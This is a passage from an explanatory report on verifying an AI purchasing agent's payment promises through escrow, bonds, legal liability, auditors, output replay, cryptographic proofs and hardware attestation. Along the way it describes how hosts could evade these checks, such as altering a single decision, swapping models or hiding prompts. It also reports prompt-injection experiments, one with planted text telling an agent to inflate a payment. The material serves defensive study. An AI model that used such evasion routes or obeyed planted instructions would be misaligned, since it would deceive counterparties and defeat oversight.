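### Copies

The process that wrote Monday's email may have ended a minute later, and a new one will handle Friday's delivery, so it is not obvious which of them made the promise. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a person or firm has delegated to it, and note that one configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. A credential can identify a particular process, but it doesn't guarantee what that process will do next. Anyone with the weights can copy them, so nobody can ensure that an agent is the only one of its kind without tying it to particular hardware.

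The seller has little reason to care which process pays. It should ask the buyer, as a company, to make the promise and to require every copy with access to the account to honour it. Each copy then has to know what the others have done. If two copies both see the delivery report, they might both pay, for a total of $100,000, or each might assume that the other had paid. Giving the promise a unique number prevents double payment if the bank accepts only one payment for each number. A shared record of completed payments helps prevent a missed payment.

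Copies of a buyer's agent can also promise the same money to several sellers. Suppose ten copies negotiate with ten sellers on Monday, and each sees $50,000 in the buyer's account before promising to pay $50,000. Every copy is sincere and would pass inspection, but the buyer owes $500,000 and can pay only one seller. The payment system should reserve the money before a copy can send its promise.

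### Making inspection less necessary

All this is a lot of work for one delivery. The two sides could instead structure the deal so that the agent's behaviour hardly affects whether the seller gets paid.

With escrow, the buyer gives the $50,000 to a third party, such as a bank, which pays the seller when the carrier records the delivery. The buyer's agents can't then spend or withhold the money, so the seller needs to examine only the escrow terms, the carrier's record and the third party. If the buyer borrows at 8% a year, holding $50,000 in escrow for five days costs about $55 plus the third party's fee. For a single known sum, that is probably cheaper than inspecting an agent.

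A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and release money, could do the same job without a bank. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that such a contract may be perfectly credible and still receive false inputs. So the carrier's record is a safer source than the buyer's warehouse here too. They also describe how whoever decides the order of transactions on a blockchain can read other people's instructions and profit by inserting their own before or after them. This risk matters more in trading than in a simple payment on delivery.

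#### How large a bond has to be

A bond is money the buyer deposits and loses if it breaks its promise. Suppose a rival offers the goods for $42,000 on Friday, so that refusing the delivery would save the buyer $8,000. Suppose also that somebody would detect and prove the breach with probability 0.8. A risk-neutral buyer, one that cares only about its average profit, compares the $8,000 with the 0.8*B* it expects to lose, where *B* is the size of the bond. It keeps the promise if

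0.8*B* > $8,000, or *B* > $10,000.

A slightly larger bond would therefore stop the buyer from switching to that rival. But if the buyer could keep the goods and pay nobody, it would gain $50,000, and the bond would have to exceed $62,500 to stop it, which is more money than escrow ties up.

False accusations raise the figure as well. If gains from a breach are *g*, the chance of catching one is *d* and the chance that an honest buyer loses its bond by mistake is *f*, the condition becomes

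*B* > *g* / (*d* − *f*).

If *f* is 2%, the $10,000 rises to about $10,256, and an honest buyer loses an average of about $205 per deal through no fault of its own.

The buyer and seller must also agree on the bond before they know Friday's prices. If the rival's quote turned out to be $20,000, the gain from refusing the delivery would be $30,000, and the bond would have to exceed $37,500 even without false accusations. Sun and colleagues similarly object that systems relying on monitoring and penalties work poorly when a breach can occasionally bring an enormous gain. They cite incidents in which people exploited such an imbalance and caused losses of $20 million.

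A bond gives the buyer a reason to choose a reliable configuration and leave it unchanged. The model may have no information about the bond. If it misreads the delivery report on Friday, a $10,000 penalty will not correct the mistake.

Reputation works like a bond made up of future business. With the same figures, a buyer that expects to lose $15,000 of later profit if caught would pay, because it has more than $10,000 at stake. But the amount is hard for a seller to estimate, and it shrinks if the buyer can start again under another name. Sun and colleagues consider agents more prone than people to this abuse, in which one party hides behind many identities.

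#### When the operator is liable

As a last resort, the seller can sue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but Air Canada did not allow applications after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

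The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to give accurate information. It did not rule that the chatbot had made a contract, so the decision is narrower than the common reading that companies must keep their chatbots' promises.

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on a case in which a company's chatbot had wrongly described two cosmetic doctors as specialists. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The court permitted an appeal against its ruling, which CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists as not final in June. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes two chatbot cases as signs that courts may hold companies strictly liable for what chatbots tell people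 on their websites, but notes that neither came from a high-level court. It also covers a 2025 California law, AB 316, that stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

A Chinese court reached a different result in a case where a chatbot invented a university campus and told the user it would compensate him if it was wrong. According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI cannot make a legally binding statement by itself and that the developer had not authorised this one to speak for the company. Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed and the judgment is final.

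These cases differ in what the company had authorised. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* separates actual authority, which comes from the instructions a business gives its chatbot, from apparent authority, which comes from what the business leads customers to believe. The Hangzhou user was talking to a general chatbot that offered to pay damages. A purchasing agent negotiates from a company address because the company wants it to make deals, so the seller has a much better argument than the Hangzhou user did. The seller should still ask for a written statement that the agent may agree to purchases of up to, say, $100,000.

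UNCITRAL's model law would also help the seller. Unless the parties agree on another method, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. It makes an exception for obvious mistakes, so the seller could not rely on a $500,000 offer for these goods if the buyer could not reasonably have expected the agent to make it and the seller should have known that.

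Parties can write a wider exception into their contract. One version in Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner's draft frees a party from any "unexpected outcome", which could let a buyer disown an earlier promise. Another frees the party only if it gives prompt notice. The seller should insist on the second version and set a deadline for notice before the goods ship.

The model's developer is a less promising target. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large AI provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Those terms make it harder for the buyer to pass on the loss, though they don't bind the seller.

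A made-up lawsuit shows how much liability is worth. If the seller would win $50,000 with probability 0.9 and spend $15,000 on lawyers either way, it expects to recover $30,000 from a buyer that does not pay. With a chance of payment *p*, shipping goods that cost $40,000 makes sense when

*p* × $50,000 + (1 − *p*) × $30,000 > $40,000,

which means that *p* must be above 0.5. The right to sue lowers the required chance of payment from 80% to 50%, provided the buyer is still solvent when the case ends. For a $500 order, the lawyers would cost more than the goods, and the right to sue would be worth almost nothing.

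### Secret prompts and trusted auditors

Some sellers will still want to know what the agent is likely to do. The buyer may have an honest reason not to show them the agent's prompt, because it contains the highest price the buyer would pay. Showing only the paragraph about payments would not be enough, because the line "Always renegotiate before paying" could be elsewhere in the prompt.

The buyer can give the full configuration, under a duty of confidentiality, to an auditor that both sides trust. The auditor looks for instructions that conflict with the promise, runs simulated deliveries and signs a short report. The report might identify the configuration by its hash and state that the agent paid in 97 of 100 tests and that no standing instruction allows it to reopen an agreed price. The seller sees the report but not the buyer's price limit.

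The value of the report depends on how often the auditor approves agents that will not pay. Suppose the seller starts with an estimate of 0.7, and the auditor approves 95% of agents that will pay and 20% of those that won't. After an approval, the estimate rises to

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92,

and the seller ships.

A buyer might also bribe the auditor for a favourable report. Sun and colleagues describe this danger for any go-between that vouches for an agent's hidden parameters, since no single party may be able to prove that the go-between lied. The seller could guard against this by choosing the auditor or asking it to post its own bond. A second auditor would help more against honest mistakes than against a buyer willing to bribe both.

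Instead of using an auditor, the buyer could use the conditional disclosure described earlier, releasing its prompt only to a program that can report nothing except whether the agent is likely to pay. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, also study why parties that can prove a fact sometimes stay silent. Silence usually looks suspicious, so parties with good news reveal it, then those with fairly good news, until little remains hidden. This stops when proving one fact exposes another, as in their example of the army inspection. A buyer's refusal to show its prompt is therefore only weak evidence that it plans to cheat.

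## Checking outputs by replay, statistics and cryptographic proof

An auditor may approve the configuration of the buyer's agent on Monday, but the seller also needs to know whether that configuration produced Friday's answer. Suppose the 1,000 units arrive on time and the agent offers $43,000 instead of paying $50,000. The buyer insists that the declared weights, prompt and sampling rule produced this message. But the seller would have received the same sort of email if the host (whoever runs the model) had secretly used another model or prompt.

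Researchers have mostly studied hosts that cheat to save money, for example by answering many requests with a cheaper model. The seller worries instead that somebody altered one valuable decision. Several of the methods below are good at detecting the first kind of cheating but poor at detecting the second.

### Comparing samples of text

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well customers can detect a swapped model from its answers. The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. The models usually named their family and developer, but they reported their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also defeat this test with a system prompt. Telling other models that they were Llama, made by Meta, greatly reduced the test's accuracy.

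Another option is to train a classifier to recognise a model's style. In earlier work, classifiers distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues tried to use this method to distinguish four models from their quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision and cost less to run. Their classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance.

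A statistical test can compare whole distributions of answers instead. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the declared model, and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the host, the test estimates

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where *k* counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. It is zero if both sources have the same distribution, and grows if answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. To see whether a result could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the two sets of answers together, splits them again at random and recalculates the value.

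In a made-up case with one-word answers, the declared model writes "pay" 90% of the time and a cheaper model 70% of the time. The formula gives an MMD² of 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If the host uses the cheaper model for a fifth of requests, chosen at random, 86% of the answers are "pay" and MMD² falls to 0.0032. In general, substituting a share *q* of the answers multiplies MMD² by *q*². Here that makes it 25 times smaller, so the tester would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

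The experiments show the same weakness. For smaller models, the test detected a quantised copy in fewer than 20% of trials, and usually in about 5%, the false-alarm rate the researchers had chosen. It worked better on larger models, but lost power when the host mixed quantised and genuine outputs. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Token probabilities would give stronger evidence, but four of the 11 services Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not return any.

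A more basic problem is that the seller can't run these tests. They need many answers from the host and many from a trusted copy given the same prompt, but the seller has only one answer and doesn't know the prompt. The tests would also miss a host that ran the right model all year and swapped it for one email on Friday.

Some tests plant a secret signal in each answer to get more evidence from it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, use the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside an answer. An auditor secretly assigns each model a set of words and trains a small adapter so that those words appear more often in the model's summaries. Anyone with the auditor's key can count the words in a summary and check whether the total fits the declared model. This catches many swaps between model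 families and sizes, but the host has to take part, and the signal covers only the summary. A buyer could produce a genuine summary with the declared model and let another model decide about the payment.

### Replaying the computation

To check a particular answer by replay, a verifier runs its own copy of the model on the same context with the same seed and compares the results. If both sides use the same hardware, software and batch-invariant kernels, the texts should match exactly. Otherwise, rounding can change a token even when the host is honest, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

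Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure that difference with a method called Token-DiFR. It relies on a way of drawing tokens that most current serving software uses. The sampler adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and the sampler multiplies them by the temperature, this gives the same probabilities as the softmax formula. The seed determines the random numbers, so the verifier can reproduce them. It then proceeds as follows:

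1. It feeds the whole context and the host's answer into its trusted copy, which calculates the scores for every position at once.
2. At each position, it recreates the random numbers from the seed and adds them to its own scores.
3. It subtracts the total of the token the host reported from the highest total. The result is zero if the host reported the token the verifier would have picked.
4. It caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on runs it knows to be honest.

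In the earlier example, "keep" has a score of 2 and "break" a score of 0, at temperature 1. Suppose the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 for "keep" and 1.1 for "break". The totals are 2.3 and 1.1, so an honest host should report "keep". If a host reports "break", the total for its choice is 1.2 below the highest total. That gap is about 20 times the typical shift in scores from moving to another type of chip, so rounding is unlikely to explain it.

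Other random numbers might make the result much less clear. If they are −0.90 for "keep" and 1.09 for "break", the totals are 1.10 and 1.09, a gap of only 0.01. An honest host whose chip rounds slightly differently could then report "break". One such flip doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison, because the verifier scores each later token given the text the host reported.

#### How much evidence 300 tokens give

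Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens, with an AUC (area under the curve) above 0.999. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen batch of text from a dishonest host using the quantised model scores higher than one from an honest host. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so the verifier still has to choose one and accept some false alarms.

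Other changes are harder to detect. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method needed up to a few thousand tokens to detect a wrong seed, a less precise cache or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With a Qwen3 model running on two types of chip, the temperature change was hard to distinguish from honest variation, though less so when the host and verifier used the same setup.

The average can also hide a change to the one token the seller cares about. In the example, changing "keep" to "break" raises the average gap over 300 tokens by only 0.004, so the verifier should also look at the largest gaps. Karvonen and colleagues describe versions of the score that weight rare, large deviations more heavily, which would suit a payment better.

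Fixing the seed leaves the host with very little choice. Without a fixed seed, any plausible text may be acceptable, and a host that can choose between two plausible tokens at just 100 positions has 2^100, or about 10^30, texts to pick from. With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched the verifier's exactly, and the remaining positions typically had only two or three alternatives. That suggests a 300-token answer has about six positions where the token can vary, and at most 3^6 = 729 possible texts. This count is rough, and a determined buyer might find a refusal among the 729, so the two sides should set the tolerance as low as the hardware allows.

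#### Fingerprints of the network's activity

The host can provide stronger evidence about the weights by sending a record of the network's internal values, called activations. In Activation-DiFR, the host compresses these into a short fingerprint. The verifier runs its own copy of the network on the same text and compares fingerprints. This method detects 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and takes 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints.

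But the fingerprint doesn't show that the model chose the words. The buyer could write the email refusing to pay, run the declared model over it and send a genuine fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about activation fingerprints in general. The seller would also need to check the sampling, which requires the seed.

#### Who can run a replay

Token-DiFR adds no overhead for an honest host, and the verifier can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as a host can generate one. The main obstacle is that the verifier needs access to the weights, the full context and the seed. Customers can already replay answers at temperature 0 if the model's weights are public. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can replay answers. If the buyer's prompt is secret, the seller has to leave the replay to an auditor.

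Replay also works better with some services than others. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, made 15,120 comparisons across nine models and seven providers and found a 5.8-fold spread in how reproducible their outputs were. The study has one author, who works for a company, but the result suggests that a single threshold will not suit every service. A threshold loose enough for the least reproducible service would miss changes in a more reproducible one that a tighter threshold would catch.

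Passing many replays limits how often a host can be deviating. According to Zhou, after *n* passed checks the rate of divergence is at most

1 − *α*^(1/*n*),

where *α* can be read as the accepted risk of error. With 59 checks and a risk of 5%, the limit is about 5%, the same figures as for the seller's test runs earlier. This is useful for judging a service over thousands of requests, but Friday's decision could still be among the other 5%. Zhou also points out that one agent nobody can verify breaks the chain for every agent that depends on it. If a separate inspection agent tells the purchasing agent that the goods are faulty, replaying the purchasing agent would not reveal whether the inspection was honest.

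### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value such as a hash that ties the host to one set of numbers. The host then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights turn this input into this output. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment and doesn't need a copy of the weights.

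Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices, and a random test can check a multiplication cheaply. Suppose a host multiplies

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the host reports C = [19 22; 43 51]. The verifier picks two random numbers, say *r* = (3, 10), and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. The first is (277, 629) and the second is (277, 639), so C is wrong. For large matrices, this takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and a host that doesn't know *r* in advance is very unlikely to get a wrong answer past it. Real proof systems use more elaborate versions of the test, link the steps of the whole network together and check the numbers against the commitment.

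*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves complete replies in this way, including the random choice of each token and the rule for when to stop. On one GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, depending on the input size, and one for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. Part of the improvement comes from Sable's newer chip, and zkLLM also hid the weights, which Sable does not.

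Proving a $50,000 decision with Sable costs 6.4 cents, so cost is no reason to skip the proof. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all of them, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. The proof for 4,096 tokens also takes up 135 MiB, and checking it takes about 19 seconds on one processor core.

The host also has to run a version of the model that Solberg converts to integers, because Sable can only prove exact arithmetic on whole numbers. On a standard collection of text, the integer version and the original ranked the same next token highest at 86.3% of positions. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. A seller who will need a proof should therefore test the integer version beforehand, because the original could make a different decision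 about the same invoice.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, it proved 24 passages of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds, but by default each proof covers only the single most probable token after the passage, and it does not check random sampling. The proof could still be valid if the buyer wrote the agent's reasoning and the model supplied only the final "no". An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties outputs to a particular set of weights.

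#### Checking less of the computation

Two other systems need far less computation because they check only part of the work. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the host commits to the activations from each layer, and the verifier then asks it to open the commitments at selected points. An algorithm picks the layers that matter most to the output. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. For those requests only, the host must prove how far the scores behind its tokens were from those of a full-precision reference model. The reference model follows the host's own token choices, so one rounding difference doesn't lead it to generate different text.

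| | Sable | TensorCommitments | IMMACULATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part checked | Every generated token | Selected layers | A random sample of requests |
| Reported cost | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 0.97% more time for the host, 0.12% for the verifier | Under 1% of the host's throughput |
| Model tested | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 2 | Several, including some that use only part of their weights for each token |
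| What the verifier needs | The full text and a commitment to the weights | The model and values from a trusted setup, but no GPU | Requests the host can't recognise as audits |

The overheads are not comparable, because the systems give different guarantees. Baser and colleagues note that their commitment checks do not establish where an output came from. A valid opening shows that a value belongs to the set the host committed to, but the host could have committed to false values. The scheme catches false values only with some probability, which depends on the points the verifier picks. The trusted setup also creates a secret that nobody may keep, because anyone who had it could forge openings.

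Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest host cheats on at least 10% of requests and does so to save computing costs or overcharge. If each audit of a false answer has only a 1% chance of exposing it, the auditor needs

log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

audits to have a 95% chance of catching the host. That is very few for a service with billions of requests. But if the host alters one answer in a million, 3,000 audits have only a 0.3% chance of including it, even before asking whether they would expose it. A buyer who cheats once to save $8,000 on goods is outside the assumptions altogether, because the saving has nothing to do with computing.

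### A prompt the verifier cannot see

Sable's verifier must receive every token the model read, including the system prompt. Solberg explains that a proof with a hidden beginning proves a different statement, so the verifier rejects it. With W for the committed weights, *x* for the emails the seller can see, *y* for the answer and *r* for the seed, the seller might expect a proof that

*y* = F(W, *x*, *r*).

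If the buyer hides a system prompt *s*, all it can prove is that

there is some *s* for which *y* = F(W, *s* + *x*, *r*),

where *s* + *x* means the prompt followed by the emails. The second statement gives the seller almost nothing. A buyer could make it true of a refusal by choosing "Never pay the agreed price" as *s*.

The buyer could fix this without revealing the prompt by giving the seller a hash *h* of it on Monday. Friday's proof would then have to show that

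*y* = F(W, *s* + *x*, *r*) and hash(*s*) = *h*.

Now the buyer can't pick a convenient prompt after seeing the rival's quote. An auditor would still have to read the prompt before the goods leave.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that commits to the hidden prompt, weights and sampling rule, and proves that an answer came from them without disclosing them. It works with the ordinary floating-point model, so the host doesn't need an integer version. These are the claims of one independent researcher. The main full proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, though a partial proof covered a 30-billion-parameter model.

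The system checks a random sample of the computation, and its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the generated tokens. These checks would expose a host that used a cheaper model for a whole answer, but an answer with one altered word would pass. Lowering the limit to 10% of tokens makes the proof take about 6.6 times the resources and would still allow a host to change "pay" to "refuse". Song explicitly excludes such small alterations. The seller would need a rule requiring that the tokens containing the decision always be checked.

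Sable derives its sampling seed from the prompt, the weights, the settings and a random number from the client. In a normal service the client writes the prompt, but here the buyer assembles the context. To prevent the redrawing described earlier, the seller should send its random number only after receiving a hash of Friday's complete context.

### What happens outside the computation

Suppose the buyer does all this correctly and proves that the agreed weights, prompt and seed produced the refusal from a context in which the warehouse reported 900 units. If the warehouse really received 1,000, the proof is still valid, because it covers only what the network did with the report. Song says his system does not protect the truth of outside tool outputs, and a replay would repeat the error. The carrier's signature on the delivery record would help if the verifier checks that the signed record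 is the one in the context. The buyer could also have left out Monday's promise or included a forged email in which the seller agreed to wait. Either would show up if the verifier saw the whole context, but might not if it saw only a hash.

The proof also covers only the text, not what the scaffold does with a payment call. Song notes that his proof concerns a computation the host holds, not which machine carried it out, so it can't show that the declared agent is the one with access to the bank account.

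Timing is the other difficulty. The seller has to decide on Wednesday whether to ship, before Friday's output exists. A proof on Friday may help in court, for instance by showing that the buyer switched to a different prompt, but it comes too late to stop the shipment. If it shows that the declared agent ran correctly and decided to break the promise, the seller has strong evidence but still hasn't been paid.

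The seller could ask for proofs of test runs before shipping. At Sable's prices, proving 100 simulated deliveries would cost $6.40 and take about two and a half hours on one GPU. The seller would then know that the declared weights and prompt, rather than a better-behaved agent kept for demonstrations, produced those 100 answers. The seller would still have to judge how closely the simulated deliveries resembled Friday's.

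## Attesting the whole agent with trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof can show that agreed weights produced an email, but not which machine ran them or what the scaffold did next. Trusted hardware can attest the network and the scaffold together, and it can sign a record of one answer in a fraction of a second. However, the seller has to trust the company that made the chip.

### How remote attestation works

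A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that isolates the code running in it from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts this area's memory with keys that the operating system never receives. An administrator with full control of the server therefore can't read the agent's prompt there or edit its code while it runs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a server with others.

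Isolation alone doesn't tell the seller which code is running. Remote attestation does, in four steps:

1. The machine hashes each piece of software as it loads and combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement.
2. The seller sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce, using a key that the buyer can't read.
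4. The seller checks the signature with a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, checks that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The nonce stops the buyer from sending Monday's report again on Friday.

One common way to combine the hashes starts with R₀ = 0 and updates the value for each component:

Rₙ = hash(Rₙ₋₁, hash(componentₙ)).

The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. If the prompt is one of the components and somebody adds "Always renegotiate before paying" to it before it loads, the final value changes. The seller can tell from that value only that something is different, so the machine can also send a list of each component's hash. The seller recalculates the final value from the list and sees which component changed.

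The running program can put its own data into the signed report. If it adds a hash of the email it received and the email it wrote, the report ties that reply to the measured code.

Language models usually run on GPUs, so the protection must cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Blackwell chips. The processor and the GPU each produce a report, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. The hardware then protects the weights, prompts and generated tokens in memory and on the links between chips.

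The seller still needs to know which measurement to expect. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A measurement identifies good code only if it traces back to audited source code that others can rebuild exactly. If the buyer supplies only a hash, the seller can confirm that the program is the same on Friday as it was on Monday, but can't tell what it does.

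### Measuring the buyer's agent

The table applies this to the purchasing agent, assuming that the whole agent runs inside the protected area.

| Part | What a report can contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, payment program, tool list | A hash taken when they load | Whether the code can load new parts later |
| Weights and adapters | A hash taken when they load | How the model responds to each context |
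| System prompt | A hash of the fixed text | Details added at each step, such as the date |
| Sampling | The settings, as part of the scaffold | The seed for each run |
| Memory | A hash of a snapshot | Every later email and note |
| Emails, quotes, delivery record | A hash of what the model read | Whether any of it is true |
| Bank, carrier, the buyer's staff | Nothing | Everything they do |

The first four rows suit attestation because the parts can stay the same all week, apart from the details and the seed. Memory is harder to attest because the seller can compare Monday's snapshot with a hash it already has, but nobody could have known the hash of Friday's memory in advance. The agent can still include the new hash in its report, and an auditor could later use it to check whether the buyer had produced the right memory file.

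### Omega: measuring an agent in layers

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a platform that measures most of these parts. The obvious alternative, giving each agent its own protected virtual machine, has three drawbacks: each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, AMD's chips allow only around 500 per server, and each machine's attestation report covers one large image without separating the model from the agent's code.

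Omega puts many agents into one protected virtual machine and uses privilege levels to separate them. A small monitor runs at the highest level. Below it, an orchestrator starts the agents and checks their messages. The agents and the network run at the lowest level and can't alter the software above them.

Omega also takes its measurements in layers. It measures the monitor, the system software, the orchestrator and the GPU's state once, when the platform starts. It measures the agent's code, model and adapters when somebody first uses them, and stores the results. For each request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the output, then combines these measurements with the stored values and a fresh nonce.

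In the tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. A first answer would need about 26 seconds of attestation, and later answers much less. Excluding measurement time, each step of an agent's work took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs.

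Omega also encrypts each entry in the agent's long-term memory and numbers it with a counter that only goes up, so a buyer couldn't secretly restore a copy from before Monday's promise.

Because a measurement doesn't control what an agent does, Omega adds a policy engine that checks every tool call from outside the agent. When Bodea and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the agent's context, about 98% of the attacks succeeded without the engine and none succeeded with it. In one attack, the planted text told the agent to add 1,000 to a payment to a seller. Omega handles this by having a person confirm the transfer, so the payment depends on that person.

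Stopping an attack didn't always mean the agent could complete its task. For example, an agent might block a bad transfer but still fail to pay the seller. One model made the correct tool call 99% of the time under normal conditions and 71.2% with a planted instruction. Turning on the policy engine raised the latter figure only to 81%.

The prototype behind these results ran without the privilege levels or the measured startup. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate test that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. They assume that the hardware works correctly, and they exclude physical attacks, denial of service and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing). Assuming that the chip maker's attestation is sound, they also proved, with a tool for checking security protocols, that a valid report means a genuine Omega system computed the result.

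Omega mainly protects an agent's users from the cloud company that hosts it. But the seller is worried about the buyer, who might choose the host, the agent's code and its policy. The seller would therefore have to agree on the policy with the buyer beforehand and receive the reports itself.

### A public rule around a private agent

A buyer may not want to disclose its agent at all. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) separates the part that outsiders can check from the part that stays secret. The public part is a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's messages or tool calls, inside a wrapper that all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through. The hardware measures the wrapper and guardrail before the developer's private agent loads, so the measurement doesn't cover the agent.

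For each answer, the hardware signs the measurement together with

*d* = hash(*x*, *r*),

where *x* is the message to the agent and *r* is its response. Anyone can build the public code, calculate the expected measurement and check the report offline. When Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail, a byte of the report or the final response, verification failed every time.

Producing an attestation report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. Running the guardrail and the agent in protected hardware made them 25% to 38% slower. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent, but five days of continuous use would still cost only about $23.

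Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their method as proof of safety, because a guardrail can run as promised and still miss unsafe content. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails they used, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test. A dishonest developer can also test messages against a public guardrail until one gets through. A flaw in the wrapper might let the private agent bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text that can't run as code.

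Much of the tested system also ran outside the hardware. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on an external service, as did Llama Guard. The attested code fixed which services the wrapper called and how, but the user had to trust those services to run the right models.

A filter can't make an agent pay, so to support its promise to the seller, the buyer could use the short payment program suggested earlier. It would publish the program and put it in the measured wrapper, but keep its negotiating prompt private. The seller could then read the code that sends the $50,000 and check that this code was running. Attestation is most useful when the measured part is short enough to understand and makes the decision itself.

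### Comparing model, tools and prompt before a run

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose a check for agents that deal with agents at other organisations. Each organisation issues identity tokens to its own agents. A token can list the agent's approved model and tools and a hash of its approved system prompt. If it does, every request must include a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiving organisation compares that report with the token. The check is meant to catch an agent whose identity is valid but whose configuration has changed, which is a separate problem from a stolen password or forged certificate.

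The experiments used a simpler version. All the organisations ran in one simulated process, and the check compared the current values with the approved ones without a signed hardware report. The check ran once, when a request first entered the system.

| Attack | Stopped with no defences | Stopped with the configuration check |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Tampering with the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
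| Replacing a tool | 79% | 100% |
| Hiding an instruction in data | 51% | 52% |

The check runs after identity and certificate checks, which made little difference to these attacks. Some attacks failed even without a defence because the model refused to cooperate. A replaced model carried out the task without refusing, so there was no such warning. The figures in the last row barely change because hidden instructions leave the model, tools and prompt unchanged.

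The three perfect scores are unsurprising, because the experiment changes a value and the check compares it with the original. Nguyen and Husain say that their released software relies on reports from the calling agent's own host and can't detect when a compromised host falsifies them. They suggest hardware attestation as a remedy but have not built it.

The buyer also approves its own configurations, so if its purchasing department adds the line about renegotiating and approves the new prompt, the agent still gets a valid token. The check would protect the buyer from an intruder, but the seller would still be exposed to any change the buyer approves. To protect itself, the seller would have to record the approved hashes on Monday and reject any others until it is paid.

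### Signed records of actions

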